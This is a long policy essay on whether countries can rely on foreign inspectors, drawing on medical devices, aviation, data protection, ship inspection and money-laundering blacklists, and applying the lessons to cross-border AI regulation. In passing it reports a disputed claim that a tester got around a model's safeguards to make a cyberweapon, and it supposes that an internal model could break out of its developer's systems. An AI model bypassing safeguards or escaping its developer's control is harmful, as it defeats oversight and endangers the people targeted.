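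The next test is cybersecurity, which may be closer to AI. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the US and EU promised to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. They also said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, which is much more ambitious because it means accepting foreign rules. In June 2026 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE was still urging them, in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), to begin with product testing.

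### Switzerland becomes a third country

The EU's agreement with Switzerland on medical devices was based on common rules, unlike its agreement with the United States. Switzerland had aligned its law with the EU's, each side designated and supervised its own certification bodies, and from 2002 each accepted the other's certificates. The agreement lapsed on 26 May 2021 even though nobody had found fault with the Swiss certification bodies.

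A new EU regulation on medical devices took effect that day, and the agreement needed an update to cover it. According to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021), the EU had refused to update any of its treaties with Switzerland until the Swiss signed a broader one covering their whole relationship. The Swiss government, which thought its parliament and voters would reject the broader treaty, abandoned the talks on the same day. The EU had offered a transitional arrangement in March, but the two sides didn't agree on it, so even existing Swiss certificates became invalid, as *EU-Switzerland* explains. The Commission called the dispute "fundamentally a level playing field issue".

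Switzerland's medical technology sector had 1,400 companies and more than 60,000 employees, according to Industry Europe's *Switzerland, EU heading for Brexit-style trade clash*. Manufacturers now needed a representative inside the EU, new labels and, if they had used a Swiss certification body, a new certificate. The industry's association estimated the cost at 114 million Swiss francs initially and 75 million a year afterwards, or about 2% and 1.4% of the sector's exports to the EU. The initial cost averages roughly 80,000 francs per company, which a large manufacturer would hardly notice but a small one might.

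Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates because its hospitals needed the devices. In 2022 its parliament also told the government to admit devices approved by the FDA, which would make the country less dependent on Europe. A package of agreements may restore recognition. Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) reported in February that the Council of the EU had decided to sign the package.

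A small jurisdiction that hoped to become a centre for testing AI would face the same risk. Its laboratories could lose their main market because of an unrelated dispute, even if their work was excellent.

### How much does recognition increase trade?

Most studies find that recognition increases trade, but the evidence is not very strong. Correia de Brito and colleagues discuss a survey of research up to 2009, in which six of nine studies based on interviews, questionnaires or cases found a clear increase, as did two of three statistical studies. The statistical study that found no effect examined the EU's agreement with Australia only two or three years after it began, which may have been too soon to see one.

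In a later study, Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha estimated that commitments on technical barriers in trade agreements increase trade by about 7%. Harmonising rules had a larger effect than recognising foreign ones, but for testing and certification, mutual recognition increased trade more than harmonising procedures did. Blind found in *Mutual Recognition of Accreditation* that countries in a recognition arrangement for quality-management certificates traded more food, drink and tobacco with each other between 2000 and 2008. Countries that already trade a lot have more reason to join such arrangements, so existing trade may explain part of the association.

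Recognising tests saves relatively little when the underlying rules differ. Technical barriers added about 6.5% to the cost of selling European electrical goods in the United States, and Correia de Brito and colleagues think the extra American certification can't have accounted for much more than 2%. In telecoms, barriers still added around 20%, even though the recognition agreement worked well. Most of that cost probably came from designing products for two sets of rules.

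These estimates leave out the cost of delay, which could matter more for AI. If Tern, the hypothetical AI company, expects a rival to overtake its model within six months, a second, three-month round of testing could use up half of the model's best sales period, even if the test itself is cheap. The studies also don't measure safety, since trade would increase just as much if foreign laboratories were passing dangerous products.

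### The breast implants

Europe's most notorious failure by a notified body involved medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and sold them worldwide. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system, and the resulting certificate allowed PIP to sell throughout the EU. German authorities were responsible for supervising TÜV Rheinland.

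PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant or looked at the business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. PIP soon became insolvent.

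Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland instead. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. According to CMS's *PIP case ECJ clarifies scope of notified body's responsibilities under MDD 93/42*, a court in Frankenthal dismissed her claim in 2013 because it found that TÜV Rheinland hadn't breached its duty of care. She lost on appeal too, and Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what that duty included.

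The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that, under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the judges confirmed that the notified body's role is to protect patients but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue it.

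The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP had deceived TÜV Rheinland too, as the company maintained, and a determined fraudster can get past a careful assessor. But TÜV Rheinland made its eight visits by appointment, which gave PIP plenty of time to prepare.

An undercover investigation in 2012 showed that a manufacturer looking for a lenient assessor could find one. Reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a manufacturer with a metal hip implant modelled on one that its maker had recalled as dangerous, and they found notified bodies willing to help the implant reach the market. The investigation couldn't establish how many real manufacturers had found lenient assessors this way. The PIP case doesn't show that manufacturers look for them, because nothing suggests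 that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for leniency.

From 2013 the EU introduced surprise audits and had teams from several countries reassess the notified bodies. The 2017 regulation went further by requiring a surprise audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years, with tests of samples. It also requires national and Commission experts to jointly vet each notified body before it can start work.

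The tighter rules left too few assessors. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the peak of the old system, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, these bodies had issued roughly 2,000 new certificates, while nearly 23,000 old ones still needed replacing. Hospitals feared device shortages, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to replace their old certificates. The EU AI Act faces a similar shortage of notified bodies. A government that tightens the rules for assessors will probably have fewer of them for several years.

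### Who should pay the auditor?

TÜV Rheinland's customer was the company it was supposed to check. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that measured how much this arrangement matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. For two years the researchers left about half of 473 plants under this system. They randomly assigned auditors to the other plants, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had a separate team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

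Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% actually did. They often recorded readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence available on assessors that companies choose and pay, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It doesn't show how much each reform would have achieved alone, since the researchers introduced several together. A German testing company may also have a more valuable reputation than a small auditor in Gujarat, and so be less willing to falsify a result.

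The remedy would be easier to apply to AI in one respect, because a second team with access to the model can repeat a test on the same version without travelling to a factory. But Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and regulators have few comparable limits for what a frontier model may do. Without one, the two teams could get the same result and still disagree about whether the model should pass.

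### Two authorities and one aeroplane

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets safety requirements. The authority in its home country does most of the assessment. Other authorities then carry out a shorter check, known as validation, and issue their own certificates. They therefore rely heavily on the home authority but still make their own decisions. A 2008 agreement helped align American and European procedures and made validation quicker, according to a 2022 comparison by GAO.

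The home authority for Boeing aircraft is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor, and neither authority had fully understood the danger. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people (Fortune, 2020).

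After the crashes, other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, EASA did so a day later, and the FAA followed a day after that. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and delegate none of that work. Broderick and Flottau's *MAX Review Spotlights Aircraft Certification Changes* describes EASA's commitment to rely on its own conclusions. EASA also reviewed parts of the design beyond the faulty software, which its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* calls an extended design review.

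The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and EASA followed in January 2021, after working with the FAA and the authorities of Canada and Brazil. EASA required new flight manuals, training for every MAX pilot and a flight without passengers for each aircraft. Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* noted that EASA had a long, specific list of further improvements for Boeing, whereas the FAA hadn't published one. It also noted that EASA had raised concerns about Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X.

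Suppose each authority misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If EASA only reads the FAA's conclusions, one flaw in ten gets through, but if it examines the design independently, only one in a hundred does. The real benefit is smaller, because both authorities depend on what the manufacturer tells them and may make the same mistakes. Repeating every check would also be very expensive, so EASA concentrates on the parts where an error could destroy the aircraft.

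European reliance on the FAA fell but didn't end. The 2008 agreement survived, and EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, has since told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters that the two agencies are again working as "trustful partners". When EASA trusted the FAA less, it could check more without refusing American aircraft altogether, and it had enough engineers to do so. A country with only three aviation experts would have had the same legal power but could hardly have used it.

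### Ireland and the technology companies

EU data protection law relies on foreign authorities to investigate companies rather than to certify products. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads any cross-border case against it. Ireland's authority therefore leads cases against Apple, Google, Meta and many other companies. It had received 21% of all complaints that national authorities referred to each other, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*.

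The Irish Data Protection Commission has to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and can't reach a compromise with the Commission, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, settles the dispute by vote, and the Commission must follow its ruling.

The Board has used this power often. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in its *2023 DPA report* (2023) that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases and demanded tougher enforcement. It had overruled only one other country, once. The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023) adds that the figure rises to 88% if three decisions from January 2023 are excluded. The total must be small for three decisions to make that much difference, so the exact percentage matters less than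 the contrast with other countries.

ICCL also found that 64% of the 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 were only reprimands. That figure covers every country's authority, so it suggests weak enforcement was not just an Irish problem. Ten national authorities had budgets under €2 million.

The Board's intervention led to much larger fines. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp up to €50 million, and after the Board's ruling in 2021 the fine was €225 million. In July 2022 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The Board insisted on one, and in 2023 Meta was fined a record €1.2 billion.

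Ireland's regulator told its critics that it had imposed two-thirds, by value, of the fines issued across Europe in 2022, and that the other authorities had accepted most of what was in its drafts. It has imposed over €4 billion in fines since 2018, more than any other country's regulator, though appeals have held up payment of nearly all of that. This is a fair answer to the accusation that Ireland does nothing, but a weaker one to the charge of leniency, because Ireland supervises the richest companies and some of its largest fines are that large only because the Board insisted.

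Ireland also challenged the Board's power to order it to widen an investigation. Privacy campaigners had complained in 2018 about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used personal data, and the Board later told Ireland to investigate more widely. The EU's General Court rejected Ireland's challenge on 29 January 2025, nearly seven years after the complaints, according to McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*.

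In late 2025, the EU adopted a procedural reform that will apply from April 2027. Lead authorities will generally have 15 months to produce a draft, with an extension for complex cases, and must share a summary of the main issues with their counterparts early on. The early summary may matter more than the deadline, because under the existing system a lead authority can investigate narrowly for years before the others see a draft. By then, they can increase a fine much more easily than they can collect missing evidence.

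### What the successes have in common

Countries have found it much easier to rely on foreign inspectors when they first agreed on what the inspectors should look for. Makers of telecoms and marine equipment followed international standards, and American and European aircraft rules are largely similar. Common rules didn't prevent the PIP fraud, however, because the assessor enforced them too passively.

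The best remedy for that seems to be observing the assessor's work directly. The FDA watched Europeans audit an inspectorate, and the researchers in Gujarat had a second team repeat the auditors' measurements. Someone who read only TÜV Rheinland's files would have seen a qualified organisation that visited its client regularly.

Regulators also need a reason to want to rely on foreign inspectors. In 1998 the drug annex mainly benefited exporters, and the FDA had to carry it out without enough money. Two decades later the FDA was short of inspectors and most of the factories it oversaw were abroad, so European reports helped the FDA itself. It could also reinspect a factory whenever a report raised concerns, much as EASA could take back work from the FAA. These powers make it less risky to trust foreign inspectors, which may make regulators more willing to do so.

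A small jurisdiction with competent officials and a narrow task can evidently satisfy a demanding foreign regulator. The FDA accepted Malta's drug inspectors in its first group, in November 2017, but didn't accept Germany's until June 2019. Germany's inspectorates are spread across its states and so took more work to assess, which means the earlier date doesn't prove that Malta's inspectors were better.

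This evidence tells us more about how foreign inspections win acceptance than about whether relying on them is safe. GAO counted the inspections that European reports replaced but didn't count the defects that European inspectors missed. The FDA might have found more problems or fewer if it had inspected the same factories itself.

AI has one advantage over these older industries. Correia de Brito and colleagues think agreement is easier in new fields, where regulators haven't yet become attached to their own procedures. But even with established rules and experienced inspectors, the FDA took about five years after closer cooperation began in 2014 to accept inspections from every EU country. At that pace, AI authorities that began observing each other's tests in 2027 would be ready to rely on those tests in 2032.

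## What can a large market do about a lax host?

A large market can act against a lax host without the host's agreement. It can refuse products that break its rules, inspect what arrives, join other countries in publicly naming the host, or withhold technology that the host's companies need. In the invented example of a small host that depended on fees, closing foreign markets was enough to make it choose strict rules. Governments have tried similar measures with cars, ships, banks and, recently, AI.

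### California's cars and Europe's chatbots

A 1970 US law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's and again let California set stricter ones. By 1994 twelve eastern states wanted to adopt California's newer limits. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*.

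A large market's law can change products sold elsewhere even if no other government copies it. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the cancer warnings that a 1986 California law requires on many products. People in other states see the warnings too, because labeling everything can be cheaper than running a separate production line for California.

The law professor Anu Bradford described the same pattern for the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) and set out five conditions for it. The market must be large compared with the alternatives, its regulator must be able to detect and punish violations, and its politicians must want strict rules. Companies must be unable to escape a rule by moving what it covers. Finally, selling one product everywhere must be cheaper than making a separate version for the strict market. Mergers meet this last condition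 because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.

AI software often fails the last condition. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical AI company, has built a strict version of its model for the federation. If it sold only that version, it would lose 8 in sales to customers abroad who want a model that refuses less. Maintaining a second, laxer version costs 5, so Tern sells both, and the federation's rule protects only against misuse by the federation's own customers. If the second version cost 12, Tern would sell only the strict one.

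Using figures from 2022, Josephson estimated how likely three kinds of California AI rule were to spread in this way. A rule for models trained on Californians' personal data had about an 80% chance. Developers can't tell which web pages in their training data came from Californians, and training a second model without those pages would be very expensive. A rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation had about a 20% chance, partly because a developer could sell a less-trained snapshot of the same model in California. Josephson also saw little public appetite for regulating large models. Risk-based rules like the EU's had about an 80% chance.

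These are one author's judgements, and the point about public appetite is out of date. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish their safety frameworks. Anyone in the world can read a published framework, so the law does automatically spread information about safety measures beyond California. But a company may still apply the measures themselves differently from place to place.

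Companies have repeatedly treated Europe as a separate market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then brought it back with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months later than in Britain. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until that spring, blaming EU competition law. In 2024 Meta went beyond delay and withheld its multimodal models from the EU.

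Most of these products eventually went on sale in Europe, so market-access rules evidently have some force even against very large companies. But the delays are poor evidence for a Brussels effect, because a company that can block a country with a few lines of code can also offer a different product there, which is much harder for car makers.

### Inspecting ships in port

A ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country's law governs its safety and the treatment of its crew. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept owners from anywhere and which critics call flags of convenience. Together these three register nearly half of the world's merchant tonnage. Under Bradford's theory, ships are a hard case for a strict market because an owner can register the same ship in another country.

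In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on port inspections. Each authority inspects foreign ships in its own ports against international conventions and shares the results with the others. It can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and the delay is expensive for an owner with cargo to deliver.

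The Paris authorities also publish a ranking of flags, based on three years of results. The formula starts from an acceptable detention rate of 7% and allows a margin for luck. For a flag with *N* inspections, the boundaries are:

0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*))

A flag with more detentions than the upper boundary goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower boundary goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. A flag whose ships were inspected 1,000 times goes on the black list if 84 or more of those inspections led to detention, and on the white list if 56 or fewer did.

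Port authorities inspect a ship more often if its flag has a poor record, and they can ban a ship with a blacklisted flag from the region's ports after repeated detentions. A registry's laxity therefore causes problems for shipowners, so a registry that wants customers has a reason to become stricter.

The share of inspected ships that were detained fell from about 9.5% in 2000 to about 3.3% in 2010, but has since risen slowly to around 4%. Malta, Cyprus and Panama were on the black list around 2000. Malta and Cyprus reached the white list within a few years, and Panama eventually did too, but it returned to the grey list in 2023. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for many years, so a registry can welcome foreign owners and still have a good safety record.

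It is hard to say how much of this the ranking caused. Malta and Cyprus were joining the EU at the time, which gave them other reasons to improve. Europe was also phasing out older tankers, and some owners may have sent their worst ships to other regions. Other owners moved to newer registries, and flags such as Togo and Comoros have since appeared on the black list.

Some ships never call at a strict port. Since 2022, old tankers with obscure or false flags have carried Russian oil past Denmark on the way to Asia. European inspectors would board these tankers in a European port, but the tankers don't stop at one. If one ran aground off Denmark, its oil would still wash up on Danish beaches.

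A large market could inspect AI in the same way, by testing products as they arrive and publishing failure rates for each host and assessor. This would suit high-risk AI systems, which may number in the thousands, but there are too few frontier models to rank their hosts. Under the Paris formula, a flag needs at least 50 inspections without a detention to reach the white list, and no small jurisdiction will soon have 50 frontier models. A regulator would have to judge each frontier model separately and test it again whenever the company changed it.

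### The financial blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and evaluates how well countries meet them. It updates two lists three times a year. Countries on its grey list have promised to fix serious weaknesses. It asks other governments to take special precautions or countermeasures against countries on its black list, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

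The FATF can't fine anyone, so its lists take effect through banks, which ask customers from a listed country more questions or stop serving them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

Cayman has twice tightened its laws or enforcement after the FATF listed it. In June 2000 it was among the 15 countries and territories on the FATF's first blacklist, and the US Treasury told American banks to look harder at transactions with it. Cayman quickly passed stricter laws and was off the list a year later. In February 2021 the FATF put Cayman on its grey list for doing too little to punish companies that hid their owners and bringing too few prosecutions for money laundering. Cayman stepped up its penalties and prosecutions, and left the list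 in October 2023.

The second listing did Cayman less harm than one might expect. Its registered private funds rose from under 13,000 at the end of 2020 to about 16,000 three years later. It did lose business in securitisation, where a company buys loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The EU put Cayman on a list of its own in 2022, and EU law bars European institutions from investing in new securitisations from places on that list. Managers began setting up these companies in Jersey and Bermuda instead. Being listed evidently hurt Cayman most where a large market's law attached a definite penalty to it.

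An experiment suggests that pressure of this kind has changed how offshore firms behave. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of company-formation agents in more than 180 countries for anonymous companies. Nearly half of those who replied didn't ask for proper identification. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries, and those in the United States were among the worst. The study couldn't measure whether money laundering fell, and a criminal turned away in Cayman might have got an anonymous company in Delaware.

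Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar, argues in *Offshore* that AI regulation faces the same problem as the fight against money laundering. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to make election propaganda with an unprotected model. Its holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law and rents a data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum expects that enough AI companies will use such arrangements to seriously undermine regulation, and thinks international efforts to stop them "may not work very well".

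More than three years later, no major AI developer is known to have built anything like this to escape safety rules. But Nussbaum accepted that the best systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and expected smaller, cheaper models to spread to less careful organisations. That has happened, mostly because developers publish models that anyone can download and use without a company in Bermuda.

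Nussbaum also argues that AI companies will escape regulation more easily than shipowners do, since ships are large and easy to track. The port data weaken this argument, because many registries improved once ports began to count a registry's poor record against its ships. Nussbaum's main proposal, to make large technology companies check on their customers as banks do, still seems sensible. A cloud provider can see who is renting thousands of chips, much as a bank can see who is moving millions of dollars.

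AI has no equivalent of the FATF. If large markets created one, they would have to agree on a standard for hosts and decide how to treat companies from a blacklisted host. The FATF published its first blacklist more than ten years after it was founded.

### America switches off two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that, by the company's account, required it to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. Companies can easily block a country, but this rule was impossible to confine to one market because it applied to nationality.

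The government had not published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely relying on export regulations that cover technology as well as goods. These regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation, and had already done so to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

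These regulations fit a model's weights fairly well. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. But ordinary customers only send questions to Anthropic's servers, and the weights never leave. Export law has not traditionally covered such remote use, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that customers had only potential access to any dangerous answers, because the model had not yet written them.

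The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow gap that revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

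The government eased the order on 26 June and lifted it four days later. While in force, it affected regulators as well as customers. The EU had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A country that plans to test foreign models as they arrive therefore depends on the developer's home government to allow its testers access. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that Washington still hadn't published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

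In the June order, a strict home state acted against its own company, and no lax host was involved. The order shows that a developer's home state can control what the rest of the world receives, at least for a while. If Tern had started in the federation and wanted to move its weights to the island, a similar order could stop it.

### China guards the exit

China has proposed a more systematic version. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026).

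Exporting other models would need permission if they passed 10^26 training operations or 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfeng Chuang. The controls would apply when a company transfers ownership of its technology abroad, comes under foreign control, or installs an unpublished model on computers overseas. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, the start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta.

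Foreign customers could still use restricted Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The controls would therefore make it harder for a Chinese developer to leave but do little to protect people abroad from what it sells. Even a model that passes all three thresholds could reach a customer in Paris through an app without anyone testing it under the export rules, though the ministry gives misuse, such as software that writes and alters malicious code, as one reason for the draft.

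### Withholding chips

A large country that isn't a developer's home may still control something the developer needs. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, and Chinese companies partly get around this by renting computers abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. That would be a serious delay, but Moonshot would still release models. Similarly, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built highly competitive models despite the controls, and argues that better algorithms increasingly make up for missing chips.

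Chip controls are probably more effective against a small host than against China, since the host has no chip industry and far fewer engineers. Export licences can also carry conditions. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. Those requirements were meant to keep the chips from unauthorised users. The same kind of licence could require a host to supervise the models that companies train there, but few countries could impose such a condition, because few make or design anything that AI developers can't buy elsewhere.

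### Where the tools don't reach

All these tools work best when a known company sells a product in the large market from its own servers. The table shows what happens in three harder cases.

| Case | Refusing the product | Testing on arrival | Listing the host | Withholding chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | Stops companies from offering it, but not private use | May find a danger, but can't recall the copies | Helps only before publication | Slows training, but has little effect on copies |
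| The developer uses the model only internally | Nothing to refuse | Nothing to test | Can push the host to supervise | Works if the developer needs the chips |
| The developer sells only in other countries | Nothing to refuse | No right to demand access | Can push the host to supervise | Works if the developer needs the chips |

Downloadable models are the hardest of these. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Governments have mostly not tried to control published weights. According to *The open weight paradox*, the first American controls on model weights, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May, exempted publicly released weights. China's draft has a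 similar exemption.

A large market could target the companies that run published models for other people. American proposals for Chinese models include making companies liable for hosting them, Lawfare reports, and the Treasury secretary has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Liability would make cloud providers careful, and it would fit Nussbaum's idea of treating them like banks. But liability wouldn't affect a criminal who runs the model on private machines. For a truly dangerous model, the only reliable time to act is before publication, when the host jurisdiction still has power over the developer and the large market may have very little.

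A model that never leaves the company can also be dangerous. Tern might use one for its research, and thieves could steal it, or it might break out of Tern's systems. According to Josephson, Bradford argues that the EU finds it much easier to refuse a product than to police conduct abroad that never enters its market, and gives human rights as an example. If Tern sells something else in the federation, the federation could get around this by making those sales conditional on how Tern handles all its models, but it couldn't do this to a company that sells nothing there.

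Sales elsewhere are a problem for the same reason as the tankers off Denmark. If Tern sells its laxer model only outside the federation, a customer abroad can still use it to attack a hospital inside. The federation can prosecute attackers if it can find them, but it can't withdraw a product it never admitted. It would have to pressure the host by listing it or threatening its chip supply, which would require allies or a place in the chip industry.

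### Protection in disguise

A government could use any of these tools to help its own companies and justify this as a safety measure. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of doing so in October 2026, after Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the order a typical act of "overstretching the concept of national security". The ministry had published its own draft controls four days earlier, also citing national security.

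Governments may also want rent, meaning the extra profit from controlling something others can't do without. An essay in Lawfare argues that American policy rests on a mistaken belief that the country can capture most of AI's economic gains by reserving its best models for itself. Small jurisdictions have an older complaint of the same kind, since the FATF has never put the United States on either of its lists, even though American agents did badly in the shell-company experiment.

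Supporters of these tools can reply that mixed motives don't make a rule useless. A limit on help with cyberattacks protects a hospital whether or not it also frustrates a foreign competitor. Rules can also be designed to be hard to abuse, by publishing the criteria, applying them to domestic companies and giving everyone a way to get off the list. The Paris authorities use the same formula to rank their own members' flags and Panama's. The FATF has grey-listed two of its own members, Turkey and South Africa, and removed both after they made changes.

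By that measure, the June order was badly designed. Anthropic said the letter didn't specify the security concern, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order in effect turned a voluntary system into a licensing system. China's draft at least has published thresholds and was open for comment until 15 November, although the thresholds are based on size and rank, which are poor measures of danger.

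These tools may also stop working if governments abuse them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the June order gave other countries a reason not to build their future on American AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* warns that allies who see American controls as protectionist or unpredictable may develop AI in other ways, and that very broad controls could encourage the jurisdiction shopping they are meant to prevent. A host that can get its chips and customers elsewhere has much less to fear from a large market, so a government that wants to keep this leverage for safety has a selfish reason not to use it for trade.

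## What would a passport for frontier AI models need?

A passport for frontier models would let Tern, the hypothetical AI company, sell a model in every participating country once its home authority had approved it. No government offers one yet. The main proposals for something similar differ over whether the host's government or a private assessor would have to earn other countries' trust.

### Certifying the host

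*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country had written agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. Under one version, a certified country would require licences for large models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Data centres could not rent computers to unlicensed developers, so it would be difficult to train a large model in secret. The paper's example of a large model takes more than 10^24 operations to train. California's 2025 law uses a threshold a hundred times higher, so the organisation would have to revise its standards often.

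Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, including goods made with the help of uncertified AI, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. The scheme could also require a country to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each leaves that burden to the others. Under this requirement, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would put its own exports at risk.

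Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version could unravel if a major market left. The organisation also seems unlikely to decertify the United States or China. The ban on goods would be hard to apply too, since a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a chair.

The most useful part for small hosts is an inspection service. At a government's request, the organisation would monitor companies itself and leave the penalties to the host. This would cost less than setting up a national inspectorate in every small country, and outsiders would probably trust the results more. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared the agency's work to lift inspections and doubted that a notice from the building's owner would be as credible.

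Countries with leading developers would probably not admit inspectors from an international organisation, because the inspectors might pass technical secrets to rivals. These countries would supervise their own companies, and the organisation would assess only that supervision. A club of allied countries could start sooner and share more information, but it would have less legitimacy outside its membership.

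### Licensing the assessor

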